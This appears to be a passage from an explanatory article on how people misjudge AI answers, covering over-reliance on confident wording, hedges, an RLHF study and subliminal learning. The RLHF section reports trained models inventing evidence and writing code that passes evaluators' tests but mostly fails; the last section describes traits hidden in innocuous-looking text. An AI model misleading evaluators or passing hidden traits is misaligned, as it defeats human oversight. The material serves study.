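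In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and some users complained that the new model was colder. GPT-5 was indeed less validating, but when psychiatrists at Stanford University and the organisation Common Sense Media compared the two models, it was better at detecting mental health problems. People may be good at noticing that a familiar model has changed, but whether they like the change does not show whether it is safe.

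### Reliance on confident wording

A confident tone can mislead people when they judge answers they cannot check. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, began by measuring how often confidently worded answers were wrong. They had three models from 2024 answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages, and instructed them to include a phrase such as "I think" or "I am 100% sure".

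For the second part, the researchers recruited three groups of 45 bilingual people, who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in their other language. Each question came with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's…". Participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. The table shows the results for strongly confident wording.

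| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on the reply | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o was wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B was wrong | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |

On average, participants relied on 65% of the confident replies, which is not necessarily too much. If all the replies had come from GPT-4o and had been as accurate as its multiple-choice answers, participants could have relied on every one and been wrong only 11 to 16% of the time. But the same wording from a weaker model would deserve much less trust, and readers cannot tell from the wording which kind of model produced it.

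Confident wording was a somewhat useful sign that GPT-4o's answers were correct. Its confident English answers were right 89% of the time, compared with 81% for all its English answers. For the small Llama model, the figures were 62% and 59%, so its tone was nearly useless as a guide to accuracy.

Rathi and colleagues also multiply the reliance rate by the error rate to estimate how often people would accept a confident wrong answer. For GPT-4o, the result is 7% in English and 12% in Japanese. These estimates are rough because the two rates come from different questions, and the calculation assumes that people are as likely to rely on wrong answers as on right ones. Someone who saw the whole answer might recognise some of the errors.

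People interpreted hedges differently depending on the language. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but the bilingual participants were also more willing to rely on hedged replies in Japanese. Someone used to frequent hedging may treat it as politeness rather than doubt.

People relied even more on answers with no marker of confidence than on strongly confident ones. This matters because models rarely express uncertainty unless asked. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from excerpts. It was wrong 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses, so at least 59% of its responses were both wrong and unhedged.

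### Whether hedges reflect internal confidence

The frequency of hedges in a model's text does not show whether it hedges in the right places. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 11 sets of questions. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the same question K more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted that sentence:

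confidence = 1 − (number of contradicting answers) / K

If two of ten new answers contradict a sentence, the model's confidence in that sentence is 80%. The researchers then averaged the confidence of all the sentences containing a particular hedge. A model might use "perhaps" when it is 90% confident. This would be odd by human standards, but an attentive reader could learn to interpret it if the model was consistent.

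The models did not use hedges very consistently. GPT-5's average confidence when it used a given hedge predicted its confidence on new questions from the same set with a typical error of 11 percentage points, but the error rose to 26 points on questions from a different set. For several models, the confidence behind a given hedge tended to be higher on sets where the model was more accurate. A reader who learns what "probably" means in a model's answers about one subject could therefore misread it in answers about another.

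Different hedges also reflected similar levels of confidence. The paper measures this spread as the standard deviation of the hedges' averages divided by the overall mean. The text gives a range of 0.17 to 0.29, but the results include values of 0.08 for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so newer models may distinguish even less between hedges.

Whether a model hedged at all was more informative than which hedge it chose. Liu and Cohan ranked the hedges by confidence, counting sentences without a hedge as one category. Qwen3-32B's rankings were very similar across question sets (a correlation of 0.88), but the correlation fell to 0.27 when that category was removed. The researchers had told the models to hedge when uncertain, so the lack of a hedge would mean less in an ordinary conversation.

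The measure of confidence is also limited because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time counts as fully confident. Even hedges that matched this measure perfectly would not warn readers about such errors.

In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer and colleagues compared how confidently five commercial models worded their answers with whether the answers were right. The match ranged from perfect to reversed; in some cases, confident wording was more common in wrong answers.

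People also interpret hedges differently. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, collected 560 AI-written answers with expressions of confidence in seven languages. For each one, seven to ten native speakers gave the lowest and highest confidence the AI seemed to have. The typical range was 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language. Japanese speakers rated strongly confident expressions lower than most other groups did. Rathi's Japanese speakers, however, relied on confident replies more than they did in English, so how confident a phrase sounds does not determine whether people act on it.

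The researchers then tested 23 versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the models assigned to the options matched their accuracy best, followed by hedges and then by percentages the models wrote out. In a smaller test with open-ended questions, the confidence conveyed by hedges differed from the models' accuracy by about 49 percentage points on average. The largest commercial models may do better, but these results suggest that a careful tone is a poor guide to whether an answer is true.

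### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Preference tuning could make this problem worse if raters reward answers that only look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models, one for questions about long stories and the other for programming, comparing each before and after reinforcement learning. The reward for answering questions came from one of two models that predicted people's judgements, while the reward for programming came from passing the two simplest tests of each program.

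Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to check each answer about a story and could consult the text. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests. The table shows how often both groups accepted wrong answers.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
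| Stories, judgements of similar answers | 41% | 65% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed, so people accepted more wrong answers without getting better ones. People also did not put in less effort when evaluating the trained models. On the story questions, both versions invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more convincing and its arguments more consistent. In one case it made up quotations full of economic statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. One of the trained programming model's solutions passed all the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set.

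We can learn little about normal preference tuning from these results because the experiment had problems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the stories given to the model during training had been cut so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it.

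Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three conditions with full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They did not repeat the tests with people or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short.

The original experiment is still informative about people, because its evaluators had the complete stories but accepted most of the trained models' wrong answers. It also shows what can happen when the reward depends on how an answer sounds and nothing checks whether it is true. Real raters sometimes reward answers this way, especially on difficult questions, but we cannot tell from the experiment how often.

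### Traits that no reader could see in the text

A model's output may contain information that no reader can detect. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that one model can pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated text. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, for example by telling it that it loved owls. They then had it generate unrelated material, such as sequences of numbers, and filtered out any reference to the trait. A "student" model trained on the remaining material often acquired the same trait.

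van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with three small models. They trained each student on 10,000 number sequences. The effect on one model, Qwen2.5-7B, could be enormous. When its teacher had been told to love Donald Trump, the student named Trump in about 78% of its answers about its favourite politician, compared with 0.06% for a student whose teacher had no such instruction. But Ministral-8B was almost unaffected, and some animals became less popular after training that should have made them favourites.

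Consecutive digits, such as 123 and 678, were unusually common in the numbers, and equally common whether or not the teacher had the trait. A simple classifier trained to tell the two kinds of sequence apart had an AUROC of 53%, close to chance, and the researchers concluded that no meaningful difference could be found.

That conclusion applies to single sequences. An AUROC of 53% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.1. If this small difference is real and the sequences are independent, combining 1,000 of them would give a d′ of about 3.4, slightly more than Russell's experienced readers achieved on articles. A program could then identify the source of a large dataset even though no reader could. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes methods for finding such signals by averaging over a whole dataset.

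Besides numbers, traits have passed through code and reasoning text, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026), they passed through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, and a search for related keywords found no trace of them. A reader could understand every sentence of such a paraphrase and have no reason to suspect that it carried a trait.

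It is less clear how common the effect is in practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The replication by van der Weijden and colleagues also used LoRA, so it does not show whether the effect occurs without it.

The trait can still become obvious when the student answers questions. One student trained by a cat-loving teacher replied, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Someone who knew the original model would notice the change immediately, but only if they asked about animals.
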